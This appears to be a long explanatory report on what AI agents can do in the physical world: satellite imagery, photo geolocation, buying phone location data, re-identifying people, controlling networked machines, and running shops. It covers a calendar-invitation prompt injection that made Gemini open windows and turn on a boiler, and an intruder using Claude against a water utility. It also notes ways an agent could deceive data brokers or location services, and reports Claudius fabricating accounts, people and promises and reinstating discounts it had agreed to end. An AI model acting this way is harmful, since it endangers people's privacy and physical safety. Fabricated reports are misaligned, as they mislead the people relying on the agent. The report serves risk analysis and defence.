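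Weather data is the easiest of these to get. The US National Weather Service provides forecasts, warnings and station readings through a free API that requires no account or key. Most stations report about once an hour, which is fine for planning a delivery, but their readings can miss a sudden storm between stations.

Satellite images cover places with no cameras or receivers, although they usually arrive much later. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days and the images are free, but each pixel is 10 metres across, which is too coarse to make out a car. The best commercial satellites show details about 30 centimetres across, which is enough to count cars in a car park but not nearly enough to read a number plate or recognise a face.

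An agent can order commercial satellite images online. SkyFi, a US company that resells images from many satellites, has an API. When it launched its app in 2023, it advertised existing pictures from about $20 and new ones from about $175. An existing picture may arrive the same day but show the place as it was months earlier. A new one usually takes days, since a satellite has to pass overhead and the sky has to be clear. Radar satellites can see through cloud, but their images are harder to interpret.

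Satellite companies and governments can refuse to supply images, even to a country at war. In March 2025 the US government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images provided through an American programme. An anonymous customer with an odd request can also lose access.

### Finding where someone took a photograph

Models can also work out where a photograph was taken from clues such as road markings, plants, architecture and the language on signs. This ability is useful because people post far more photographs than any road agency does, often with no location attached. An agent could use it to check whether a hired worker's picture came from roughly the right place.

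Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) described the company's models as approaching "superhuman capabilities" at locating outdoor photographs. It compared them with players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess where street images were taken. Anthropic's *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation* shows results on 6,000 photographs from a public collection. The collection came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so models may have encountered some of the pictures in training.

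Postma and Ramalho avoided that problem by using 52 photographs that nobody had published online. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (2026), written for the investigative group Bellingcat, they asked each model for one set of coordinates for each photograph. Several models placed at least ten photographs within a kilometre of the right spot, and the best placed more than half within 25 kilometres. Claude Opus, Claude Fable and Gemini 4 Argon did best. These results are impressive because the pictures were deliberately difficult, but none of the models was close to perfect at finding the exact spot, and a location within 25 kilometres may identify only a city and its suburbs.

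*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that in most standard test sets, between 56% and 98% of the pictures came from photographers whose other work was in the reference data. A specialised system could do well partly by recognising a photographer's style or the places they often photographed. When the researchers removed this overlap from two of the tests, the previous leaders fell to fourth and third, and two general vision-language models took the top two places. The older rankings therefore understated the threat that general models posed to privacy. *Not Where You Think* (2026) adds that famous landmarks make older tests too easy, and offers 525 ordinary scenes instead.

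The exact location matters most when someone intends to act on it. Bellingcat's investigators still check each location by hand, for example by matching a building's windows to satellite images. An agent can do some of this checking, and Postma and Ramalho report promising early tests of tools that help agents do it. An agent can also combine several photographs from the same person, which may reveal their neighbourhood or daily routine even if each picture alone gives only a rough location. A traffic camera can't reveal these, but a record of where someone's phone has been can, much more precisely than photographs.

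## What can an AI agent learn from phone location data?

A phone calculates its position from satellite signals, nearby Wi-Fi networks and mobile antennas. Software on a distant server can get that position only if the phone or the mobile network sends it. Both do so constantly, and much of the information ends up with data brokers, companies that collect personal data from many sources and sell or license it. An AI agent with access to this data could estimate how busy a shop is, or find out where a particular person sleeps.

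### How a phone's position gets out

Apps need permission to read a phone's location. Android phones and iPhones let the owner deny access, allow it only while the app is in use, or allow it all the time, and choose between a precise and an approximate position. On Android, a precise position is usually accurate to within about 50 metres and sometimes to within a few, while an approximate one covers about three square kilometres. Getting permission is also the simplest lawful way for an agent to get location data. Its operator can share their own phone's position with it, and a worker it hires could do the same until the job is done.

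Many apps contain code from other companies, for example to show advertisements or count users. This code can generally use the app's permissions, so a company the user has never heard of may also receive the user's location. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that Muslim Pro, a prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, was sending users' locations to the data broker X-Mode, whose customers included US military contractors.

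Advertising auctions spread the data further. When an app has space for an advertisement, it sends an exchange a "bid request" describing the phone and its user. The exchange passes this to many advertisers' computers and runs an auction in a fraction of a second. The request typically includes the time, the name of the app and an advertising identifier, a code the phone's operating system assigns so that companies can recognise the device. It can also include the phone's coordinates. Advertisers need this information to decide what to bid, so even those that lose the auction receive it.

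The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, announced a complaint against the data broker Mobilewalla in December 2024. *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc* alleges that the company kept data from advertising auctions it lost, although the exchanges' terms forbade it. Mobilewalla estimated that about 60% of its consumer data from January 2018 to June 2020 came from auctions. It collected locations for about 77 million advertising identifiers in 2018 and 273 million in 2019, and said it could target an area with a radius of only 25 metres.

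Bid requests vary in how precisely they locate a phone. In the format used by the advertising company Equativ, the sender can state whether coordinates came from GPS, an internet address or the user (*Open RTB API integration*). Google never puts GPS positions in its bid requests. It estimates a rough location from the internet address and rounds coordinates to 0.01 degrees, about 1.1 kilometres from north to south (*Geographical Targeting*). Another exchange, The MediaGrid, makes coordinates less precise for people who opt out of tracking, apparently by limiting them to three decimal places, though its *Geo Object* is ambiguous about this. Three decimal places would still locate a phone to within about 110 metres from north to south, which in a suburb might cover only a few houses.

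Mobile operators can locate a phone without an app, because they have to know which antenna it is using to connect its calls. Their records show its location to within a few hundred metres in a city and several kilometres in the countryside. In the United States, police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of these records.

Operators have also begun selling a more limited service through APIs. A bank that suspects fraud can check whether a customer's phone is near the cash machine where someone is using the customer's card. In Spain, Orange's *Device Location Verification* takes a phone number and a circle with a radius of 2 to 200 kilometres. It returns "true", "false", "partial" or "unknown", and the time the network last located the phone. A "partial" result includes a match percentage, which is 25% if the network can place the phone only within an area of four square kilometres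 and one of those lies inside the circle. Whoever makes the request can require a fresh position or accept an older one.

Other operator APIs reveal more. Deutsche Telekom's *Device Location Retrieval* describes a service that takes a phone number and returns the area where the phone is. The example response is a circle with an 800-metre radius, though the real size depends on the network. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, lists a service that sends an alert when a phone reaches a chosen area. According to the GSMA, Vydens is building an AI-agent platform for shops on these APIs. Vydens says the alerts are the service retailers most want to become commercially available.

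An agent can't sign up for these services anonymously. Telefónica requires developers to register with both the operator and the partner that resells the service, and to get the phone user's consent (Telefónica, 2025). Orange's service in Spain can currently be used only for fraud prevention. An agent could in principle use such an API to check that a hired worker was in the right city, but a circle with a radius of two kilometres is too large to show that the worker reached the bakery.

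| Route | Precision | Delay | Who can lawfully use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| App with permission | A few metres to a few square kilometres | Seconds | The app's maker and people the user chooses |
| Embedded code | The same as the app | Seconds for the code's owner, days or months for later buyers | Companies with whatever consent the law requires |
| Advertising auction | From a GPS position to a whole city | Under a second, but only when an app requests an advertisement | Bidders, for advertising |
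| Operator's records | Hundreds of metres to several kilometres | Minutes to months | The operator, and police with legal authority |
| Operator API | An area whose size depends on the network and the service | Seconds for a fresh position | Registered developers, normally with the user's consent |

### Why removing names is not enough

Brokers often remove names and phone numbers from location data and call the result anonymous. The data still contains a list of times and places for each phone, labeled with a code. The pattern of places can identify a person almost as well as a name, because very few people live in the same building, work in the same office and visit the same gym on Tuesdays.

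In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied fifteen months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave each person's location by the hour, only as precisely as the operator's antennas allowed. For 95% of people, four times and places from their records were enough to distinguish them from everyone else in the data.

A short calculation shows why four points can be enough. One bit of information halves the number of candidates, so narrowing 1.5 million people down to one takes

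log₂(1,500,000) ≈ 20.5 bits

or about 5.1 bits from each of four points. A point supplies that much if only one person in 35 was in that place at that time, since 35 × 35 × 35 × 35 is about 1.5 million.

In fact, 20.5 bits is not quite enough, because an average of one other person would still match by chance. For a 95% chance that nobody else matches, the expected number of other matches has to fall to about 0.05. That takes about 24.8 bits, or 6.2 bits per point, so each point must fit only about one person in 74. Most points easily meet this standard, since far fewer than one in 74 people in a country are near a given antenna at three o'clock on a given afternoon. But the points have to be reasonably independent, because two nights at the same home address supply much less than twice the information of one.

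Making location data coarser does little to protect anonymity. De Montjoye and colleagues found that the uniqueness of location traces falls roughly as the one-tenth power of the data's resolution. By that rule, making the data ten times coarser reduces uniqueness by about a fifth (10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79).

A few location points can single out most people even in a large population, according to *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021). The study used three months of records from a million people. Three points singled out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93% in the full million. A statistical model in the paper estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. The study was testing critics' argument that people would be much harder to single out in a larger population.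 Khaled El Emam and colleagues had estimated that four points would single out only around 1% of people in a dataset of about 20 million.

That figure depends on the model, since nobody measured 60 million people. The researchers also proved a lower bound that relies on fewer assumptions, which was 22% for four points and 87% for five. This agrees with the arithmetic above, because going from 1.5 million people to 60 million adds only about 5.3 bits, roughly what one extra point supplies.

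Farzanehfar and colleagues also explained why El Emam's estimate was so low. His method assumed that everyone who wasn't unique matched exactly one other person in the data, which gives the lowest possible risk. When Farzanehfar's team applied the method to their own records, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the true figure was about 70%. The objection that large datasets protect people therefore looks weak, though the percentage varies with how often people use their phones. In Shenzhen, where many people made few calls, four points singled out nearly 75% of people, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research Using Mobile Phone Location Data*.

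More recent data has the same problem. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) reports reversing the anonymisation of a released dataset of 100,000 people's movements in Japan. The paper also tested several standard ways of protecting the data and found that none gave enough privacy without making the data much less useful.

### Can AI agents put names to the traces?

Once a location trace has been singled out, someone still has to connect it to a name, which used to take a skilled person hours of searching. In 2007 the researcher John Krumm tried to automate this step using two weeks of GPS data from 172 drivers and a free online directory, but he named only about 5% of them.

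An AI agent can sometimes work out whose phone a set of location data came from. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) tested this with three weeks of simulated phone data based on the real homes and workplaces of 43 volunteers in Switzerland. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched public sources for people connected with both places. They correctly named 18 of the 43 volunteers and gave a wrong name for one. The researchers' manual check found enough public information to name 25 of the volunteers, so the agents identified 72% of those who could be identified.

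Each attempt to name a person took 17 minutes on average and cost $2.24, or about $5.35 for each person correctly named. A stalker or a blackmailer could easily afford that. At $2.24 per attempt, trying to name everyone in a dataset of 12 million phones would cost about $27 million, so a buyer would probably choose whom to investigate, for example by starting with the phones that visited a particular building.

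The real success rate could be higher or lower. The simulated phones spent their nights at the right address, whereas real data has more errors and gaps. Many volunteers appeared in a public residential register, which some countries don't have. But real traces show visits to clubs, schools and friends, which would give an agent more clues than the random leisure stops in the simulation. Thees and colleagues didn't measure how well a human investigator would do, so their results can't show how much faster the agents were.

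Agents can also identify people from what they write. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the obvious identifying details and asked an agent who they were. It correctly named 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. The cost was $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers expect most pseudonymous users to be harder to identify, because the people in this test had never tried to hide who they were.

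In both studies, the agents used clues that a patient human investigator could have found, but an attempt now costs about two dollars. A trace that was anonymous in practice because nobody would spend a day on it is therefore much less anonymous now. Model developers can train their models to refuse such requests, and some of Lermen and colleagues' attempts ended in refusals, but this training won't stop someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

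### What investigations and leaks have revealed

Most people first learned the scale of the trade in phone location data from journalists. In 2019 the New York Times obtained a file with more than 50 billion positions from 12 million US phones, covering several months. The file held an average of over 4,000 positions per phone, and four are often enough to single someone out. In 2024 German reporters obtained 3.6 billion positions recorded in Germany, linked to about 11 million device identifiers.

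A later investigation by several European news organisations used two sets of phone location data that brokers had offered to potential customers as free previews. The datasets contained 278 million positions in Belgium alone. According to CyberInsider, the reporters used them to identify dozens of people, including diplomats and European Commission staff. The Record reports that the data included locations from 756 devices in the European Parliament and 264 in the Commission's headquarters. The Commission responded by telling its staff how to turn off advertising tracking on their phones.

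Governments also buy phone location data. *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group, describes Webloc, a surveillance system built on data bought from apps and advertising. Hungary's domestic intelligence service, El Salvador's national police and several US police departments used it, according to The Hacker News' *Citizen Lab* (2026). Webloc reportedly handles billions of location signals a day from up to 500 million devices (CyberInsider).

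Hackers can also steal brokers' data. According to the National Law Review, Gravy Analytics, a large US location broker, suffered a breach in January 2025, days before the FTC finalised an order against it. The security researcher Baptiste Robert found more than 30 million positions in the sample the hackers posted. Once a file like this circulates, the broker's contracts and customer checks no longer protect the people in it.

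Private uses can be as intrusive as official ones. The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla drew a boundary around the homes of a group of nurses so that a client could recruit them for a competitor. Another client wanted to know where people connected with a private lawsuit had been over the previous two years, including whether they had visited federal law enforcement offices.

### Old records and live tracking

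The free Belgian previews contained only historical data, the newest from July 2025, according to heise online's *Espionage via Online Gray Market*. The reporters published in November. Data a few months old can't show where someone is now, but it can still reveal where they live, work and worship, because most people keep the same routine.

An agent could probably get some historical data without a contract. The reporters got samples by asking for them, and an agent can write a plausible email to a broker as easily as a person can. But the broker would choose the place and period the sample covered. To get regular data about a particular city, the agent would normally need a licence, and the broker would want a company name, a stated purpose and a payment that passes the usual identity checks. An operator with a real company could supply all of these, but an agent acting alone would have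 to invent a company.

Following a chosen person live is much harder. Advertising data shows a phone only when an app reports its position, and the buyer must first work out which advertising identifier belongs to the target. In 2017, Paul Vines, Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno at the University of Washington showed that someone who already knew a phone's identifier could follow its movements by buying about $1,000 of advertising. Apple has since made the identifier harder for apps to obtain by requiring them to ask the user first.

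For years, US mobile operators sold access to customers' live locations to middlemen, who resold it. In 2019 a Motherboard reporter paid a bounty hunter $300 to find a phone, and he located it to within a few hundred metres. A Missouri sheriff had earlier used a similar service to track people without a court order. The service asked him to upload legal documents, but nobody checked what he uploaded, which included his car insurance policy. An AI agent could upload irrelevant documents to such a service just as easily.

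The big US operators ended these sales by mid-2019, and the FCC fined them in 2024. They challenged the fines, but the Supreme Court sided with the FCC in June 2026 (Techdirt, *Supreme Court Surprisingly Backs FCC Effort To Punish AT&T, Verizon For Spying*, 2026). The court later refused to help Verizon recover its $47 million, though AT&T may still get back its $57 million (Constantin, *Verizon cannot claw back its $47mn location data fine*, 2026). T-Mobile was still contesting its penalties at the end of September (Neenan, *FCC to Supreme Court*, 2026).

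The new operator APIs could again give outside companies live positions. The main difference from the old trade is that the phone user must authorise access, and the operator can check this itself instead of relying on a middleman. An agent without an approved account would therefore have to deceive both the operator and the user, or persuade the user to share their location directly, which may well be easier.

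### What the law allows

In the United States, the FTC has acted against individual brokers, including InMarket, X-Mode, Kochava, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, according to AdExchanger. The final Mobilewalla order bans the company from selling sensitive location data, such as visits to clinics and places of worship, and from collecting data in advertising auctions for any purpose except taking part in them. The FTC had never before called that kind of collection unfair. These orders bind only the companies they name, but other brokers now know what the agency may object to.

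The Justice Department's bulk-data rule, a national security measure in force since April 2025, forbids US companies from selling precise location data on more than 1,000 US devices to buyers linked to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, even if the seller has removed the names. A broker selling to other foreign buyers must get a contractual promise that they won't pass the data on to those countries. Brokers that follow the rule therefore have a strong reason to find out who their customers are, which could make it harder for an AI agent to buy data anonymously. The rule does little to protect a single victim, because one person's location data usually covers far fewer than 1,000 devices.

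Californians can ask data brokers to delete their records through the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform. It sends one request to more than 600 registered brokers, and over 325,000 people had used it by July 2026, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). That is less than 1% of the state's population. Since August 1, brokers have had to collect the requests at least every 45 days and delete matching records, with some exemptions. The platform scrambles each person's details before brokers see them, and brokers find matches by scrambling their own records the same way.

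A request that gives only a name and email address can miss location data, because a broker's trace may contain an advertising identifier but neither of those details. People can add their phone's advertising identifier to the request, but this is optional and many probably don't know they have one. Requests also don't reach brokers that never register, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that failure to register has been an early focus of enforcement. Maryland and Oregon have gone further than California and banned the sale of precise location data.

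European Union law is stricter, at least as written. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats information as personal data if someone is reasonably likely to identify the person it describes, given the cost, time and technology required. A company then needs a legal basis, such as valid consent, to collect or sell it. In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that data without names may be personal for one company and not for another, depending on whether each could realistically identify the people in it. Cheap AI agents weaken any broker's claim that its customers couldn't identify the people in its data. Thees and colleagues make a similar argument about the GDPR test.

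Enforcement has lagged far behind, as the Belgian data shows. The Bundestag's *BT Drucksache 21 2855* (2025), a German parliamentary paper, states that users only supposedly consented to much of this data sharing. A person who taps "agree" in a weather app has little idea which companies will receive their location, and once a broker has sold copies of the data abroad, a European regulator can do little to get them back.

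## Which machines already connected to networks can an AI agent operate?

When an agent orders a custom part, the machine shop still controls its own machines. Some owners let software operate their equipment directly, from laboratory robots to central heating. An AI agent has permission to use such a machine if the agent's operator owns it, rents time on it or has the owner's consent. With permission, AI systems have run tens of thousands of laboratory tests. Other machines accept commands from strangers because somebody failed to protect them, and using those is generally a crime. Intruders have mostly managed only to stop equipment from running.

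### How a remotely operated laboratory works

Language models began running laboratory equipment in 2023 with Coscientist, a system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built on GPT-4. It planned chemical reactions and wrote the code for the instruments. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) describes how it used feedback to repair code that failed. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), its developers evaluated it on six tasks and called it semi-autonomous. People made no decisions during the main chemistry experiment, but they still had to carry sample plates between machines.

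A more recent experiment automated the carrying too. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a US biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston, which customers can operate remotely through software. GPT-5's task was to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins without living cells. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure how much of it a mixture has produced. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how each design became a series of instrument runs:

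1. GPT-5 wrote a data file listing the contents of each small well on a plastic plate. A plate had room for 78 mixtures, with four copies of each.
2. A checking program rejected designs that the laboratory couldn't carry out, such as ones with an ingredient that was out of stock. The team asked for twice as many designs as it needed because some failed this check.
3. Ordinary code turned the file into settings for a procedure that Ginkgo's staff had written in advance.
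4. Robotic arms and a track moved the plate between machines that added the liquids, kept it warm for about 20 hours and measured the glow.
5. Software sent the measurements back to GPT-5, which wrote notes on them and designed the next plates.

GPT-5 therefore chose what went into the wells but not how the robots moved. Staff prepared the ingredients, loaded them along with fresh plates, and removed the used plates. They also solved problems that the model could only point out. When GPT-5 noted that identical mixtures were giving very different results, staff tested the liquids by hand and changed several so that the machines could dispense them accurately. GPT-5 also asked for ingredients the laboratory didn't have, and staff bought those they could find.

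### What the laboratory experiments achieved

In six rounds over six months, GPT-5 designed 480 plates containing 29,527 different mixtures. The whole project tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. The best mixture produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

Smith and colleagues found serious design errors in only two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 tried to get around a required volume to make room for other ingredients, and the wells received too much liquid. In the other, it made a thousandfold unit-conversion error, so the wells contained only two sugars and produced no protein. The checking program had passed both designs. These mistakes wasted little more than the plates, but a similar error could be dangerous in a laboratory that handles explosive or toxic materials.

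It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, when the model first had internet access, data analysis tools and the paper reporting the previous record, but staff had also just improved the DNA and cell extract in every mixture. The record price comes from follow-up tests that staff did by hand in small tubes, where mixtures usually yield more protein than on plates. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, also cautions against giving AI all the credit.

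Laboratory software can select the next experiment without a language model. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) describes Flex-Cat, an automated system for testing catalysts, which ran 680 experiments in three campaigns using a statistical method that predicts which conditions are most worth trying. Smith and colleagues reported no parallel run with such a method, so we can't tell from their experiment whether GPT-5 did better. A language model's clearest advantage is flexibility, since it can read a new paper or suggest an ingredient that nobody put on the list.

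Other language-model systems have completed far fewer experiments or kept people more closely involved. ChemAgents, a team of AI agents, completed six kinds of experimental task in 2025. AutoLabs writes instructions ready for the hardware, but a person must verify them before anything runs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a few demonstrations with a fixed goal and fixed tools can't show how often rare, dangerous mistakes would occur.

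OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work needed human oversight and covered only one protein. When Smith and colleagues tried to make twelve other proteins with one of the new mixtures, they detected nine. Models newer than GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, would probably design better experiments, but people would still have to fill the machines.

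OpenAI also says the results may have implications for biosecurity. A laboratory that accepts outside work can check who the customer is, whether their purpose is legitimate, and whether the order is acceptable. How strict these checks are depends largely on the company. The fixed procedures and ingredient list in the Ginkgo experiment were another safeguard, because GPT-5 could ask for something new but a person had to agree to buy it.

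### Homes, buildings and vehicles

Most smart-home devices receive commands through their manufacturer's servers. When someone sets the heating to 21°C in an app, the app sends a request to the manufacturer, which passes it to the thermostat. An agent can send the same request if the owner connects the agent to the account. Home Assistant, free software for controlling devices from many brands, has supported MCP since 2025. It lets users choose which devices an AI model can access, so an owner can let an agent dim the lights without giving it control of the front door lock.

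A smart lock can turn its bolt but can't close the door. Without a door sensor, it may report that it is locked while the door is open.

Larger buildings often have a central system for heating, ventilation and lighting. In 2018 Google reported that it had let an AI system (not a language model) adjust the cooling in its data centres every five minutes, with average energy savings of about 30%. The local control system checked each command against safety limits before carrying it out, and staff could take over at any time. In December 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries gave similar advice to companies adding AI to industrial equipment, recommending human oversight and a safe way for the equipment to keep running or stop if the AI failed.

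Many new cars accept commands through the owner's account. With the owner's approval, Tesla's API lets software lock the doors, warm the cabin or start charging, but not steer or brake. An agent could also book a driverless taxi and choose its destination, but the company's software would do the driving.

### The calendar invitation that opened the windows

A stranger can sometimes operate a machine without permission by tricking an AI agent that has access to it. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated this on Google's Gemini assistant. In tests, the researchers put a prompt injection in a calendar invitation, which the assistant read when the user asked about upcoming events. The assistant then opened the windows in an apartment, switched on the boiler and turned off the lights. The researchers didn't have to break into the devices, because the assistant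 already had access to them.

Nassi and colleagues rated the boiler and lights as a moderate danger and the open window as a severe one, because a burglar could climb in. They rated 73% of the threats they studied as high risk or worse, but many of the threats in the study involved stolen data rather than devices. They used only their own accounts, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would work on other people.

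The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to fix it. Google then added more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and programs that look for prompt injections. In a statement, it called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks. The researchers estimated that such defences could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

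For household devices, asking the user to confirm an action is probably the most useful of these defences. Someone who asks about Tuesday's meetings and is then asked whether to open the windows has good reason to say no. But if the assistant asks too often, people may get used to approving everything.

### What earlier cyberattacks did to physical systems

Attackers caused physical effects through computers long before AI agents existed. Understanding AI lists three cases that a cybersecurity expert considered the most important of the 15 years before 2023.

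Stuxnet was a computer worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium, probably about 1,000 of them. Iran replaced the machines, so the worm slowed the programme but didn't end it.

In 2015, hackers with suspected ties to Russia cut the power to about 200,000 people in Ukraine. Utility workers restored it within a few hours by bypassing the computers. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from Texas to the southeastern United States. The attackers had not taken control of the pipeline, but the company shut it for several days, and some states ran short of fuel.

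Cars have been vulnerable too. In 2015 two researchers remotely interfered with a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist was driving it on a highway. He had agreed to the test, but the attack would have worked without his consent. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

Timothy B. Lee, who wrote the Understanding AI article, found the list of three attacks reassuring. He argued that even if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging, they would be a nuisance and not a threat to humanity's existence. He is probably right about the threat to humanity's existence, but the resulting thousandfold increase in total damage would be a disaster for many of the people affected.

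### Recent attacks and the role of AI

The best-documented use of AI against an industrial target took place in January 2026 at a water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, draws on more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. An unknown intruder used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's models to analyse the stolen data.

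The intruder had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. Inside the utility's office network, Claude identified a server that led towards the control systems and judged it an important target, so the intruder didn't need to know what the server was for. Claude's attempts to log in failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder had reached the control systems. Dragos concluded that AI had saved the intruder a great deal of time but hadn't provided any new ability to attack industrial equipment.

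In late July 2026, a much larger series of attacks disrupted water systems across the United States. The attackers tampered with programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that operate equipment such as pumps and valves. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency said this had caused flooding and loss of water pressure (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of about 100 systems that the attackers had targeted (Kovacs, 2026). Officials suspected Iran but had not confirmed its involvement.

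More than 30 of the systems were in Minnesota. In Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, the attack shut down the well and the treatment plant, leaving residents with only the water stored in the tower (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*). The mayor said workers isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes. In Plymouth, which has about 80,000 people, crews kept the water running throughout. Most of the affected utilities across the country also kept water running by switching to manual control, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*.

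It is unclear whether AI helped cause these disruptions. In August, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts aimed at a widely used family of industrial controllers. Their warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), says this greatly reduces the skill and time an attacker needs. But they judged that the attackers were probably gathering information and preparing for later disruption, so the warning is not evidence that AI-written scripts stopped the pumps in July.

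*AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) also covers a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers had caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant. The wider electricity supply was unaffected. The case is hard to assess because the type of plant and the devices involved had not been made public.

Tests suggest that some models can now plan such attacks well. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a particular goal. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't easily check the results or explain the gap. The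 models only wrote plans, and Frenos gave them information that a real attacker would have to find.

### Why access to a controller is not control of the result

An intruder who can send commands to a pump may be able to stop it. Producing a particular result, such as cutting off one neighbourhood without the rest of the town noticing, is much harder because the intruder would need to know which pipes the pump feeds, how much water is in the tower and what the staff will do when an alarm sounds. The controller may contain only numbered settings, and what they affect may be recorded only in old drawings or known only to an employee.

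AI reduces part of this difficulty. Attackers once had to study manuals or buy a device to learn how it worked, but they can now learn about standard equipment from a model in minutes. The model has much less information about local changes, such as a valve that a town replaced without updating the drawings. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reports that water operators think it might be difficult to poison a supply remotely, though one could imagine an attacker damaging a pipe.

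Safety interlocks limit what a bad command can do. They are devices or programs that stop a process when it becomes dangerous, regardless of the main controller's commands. A mechanical relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, and no command sent over a network can keep it shut. Interlocks that run on computers are less secure, and the August warning lists tampering with them as a possible danger. In 2017, intruders reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The system detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led investigators to the intruders.

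Staff can also take over by hand, as they did in Ukraine and Minnesota. This works best when equipment still has manual controls and someone nearby knows how to use them. Cavendish, Vermont, has only two water and wastewater operators. They might manage for a few hours, but running everything by hand for weeks would be much harder, especially if neighbouring towns also needed help.

Keeping controllers off the internet prevents most remote attacks. Understanding AI recommends putting safety-critical systems on a separate network run by workers on site, as part of a broader proposal to keep infrastructure under human control. Malware can still reach a separated system. Iran's centrifuge controls were not connected to the internet, and Stuxnet probably reached them on a device that somebody carried in. But an attacker on a distant server would need a person's help to do this, knowing or unknowing.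 According to the August warning, some owners don't realise that a contractor has exposed their controllers by setting up remote access.

These barriers protect a water system much better against someone who wants to run it than against someone who only wants to break it. To run one secretly, an AI system would have to avoid the staff's notice for months while still depending on them to replace worn parts and deliver chemicals. An attacker who wants a shutdown needs to succeed only once, and the staff may turn the plant off themselves as a precaution.

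Some operators avoid the problem by leaving equipment unconnected. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he loves technology but has kept internet-connected controls out of his wastewater system. He said keeping them updated and secure would take too much money, time and expertise.

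## How have AI agents done at running real shops and cafés?

Running a shop uses most of these channels at once. An agent has to order goods, hire people to stock the shelves, deal with customers and suppliers, and learn from cameras or staff what is happening in the shop. It has to do this for months, and early mistakes can cause later ones. Since 2025, AI agents have run several small businesses with real money, nearly all of them set up by Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests what agents do when they have real responsibilities. The agents have been much better at opening businesses than at making them profitable.

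### The office vending machine

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a tiny shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked on Slack to its customers, who were Anthropic employees. When the fridge needed restocking, Claudius emailed Andon Labs, whose staff came and filled it. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, and the email tool couldn't reach anyone else. The trial therefore tested the agent's business sense more than its ability to deal with real suppliers.

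Claudius was good at finding unusual products, such as a Dutch chocolate milk, and refused to supply harmful ones. But Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent said it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, it bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were 99% of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

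The agent also made things up. For a while it told customers to send their payments to an account that didn't exist. On March 31 it described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this behavior.

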